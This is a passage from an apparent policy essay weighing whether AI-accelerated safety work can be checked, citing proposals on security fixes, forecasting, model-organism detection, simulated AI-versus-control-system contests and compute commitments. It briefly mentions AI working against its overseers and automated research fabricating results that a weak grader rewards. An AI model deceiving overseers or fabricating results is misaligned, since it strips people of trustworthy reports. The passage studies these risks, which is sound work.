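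Some protective work does have good checks. A program can test whether a software repair closes a security hole, although skill at finding holes also helps attackers. Events eventually show whether forecasts were right, and developers can train models on past questions if they keep the answers out of the model's data. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's proposal looks strongest for tasks like these.

Wehner proposes making more safety work checkable, for example by creating misaligned models for researchers to detect, or by building simulated contests in which an AI attacks a control system and people defend it. This should help where the simulation resembles the real problem. But Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, finds problems in evaluating automated safety research even when the AI isn't working against its overseers. A weak grader could also reward fabricated results,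 like those in Welleck's test.

The size of the gap matters as well. In one of Wehner's illustrative scenarios, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but safety research only in 2032. Two years of progress would add 28 points at 14 points a year, or 280 at ten times that pace, if the scale still applied. The boosts with known release dates were between about 2 and 9 points, too small to close such a gap.

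Controlling access and computing power doesn't require an automatic check. Wehner suggests that a company could use each new model only for safety research for its first month, or commit a share of its computing power to it. This would help most where the model is already useful for safety work, but rivals could use the month to catch up.

Developers could also refrain from training models on the most dangerous tasks. This slows dangerous capabilities instead of advancing protective ones, so it avoids the problem of checking protective work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt object that someone else may do the training anyway. MacAskill answers that few companies can afford the largest runs, which is convincing for pretraining but much less so for fine-tuning.
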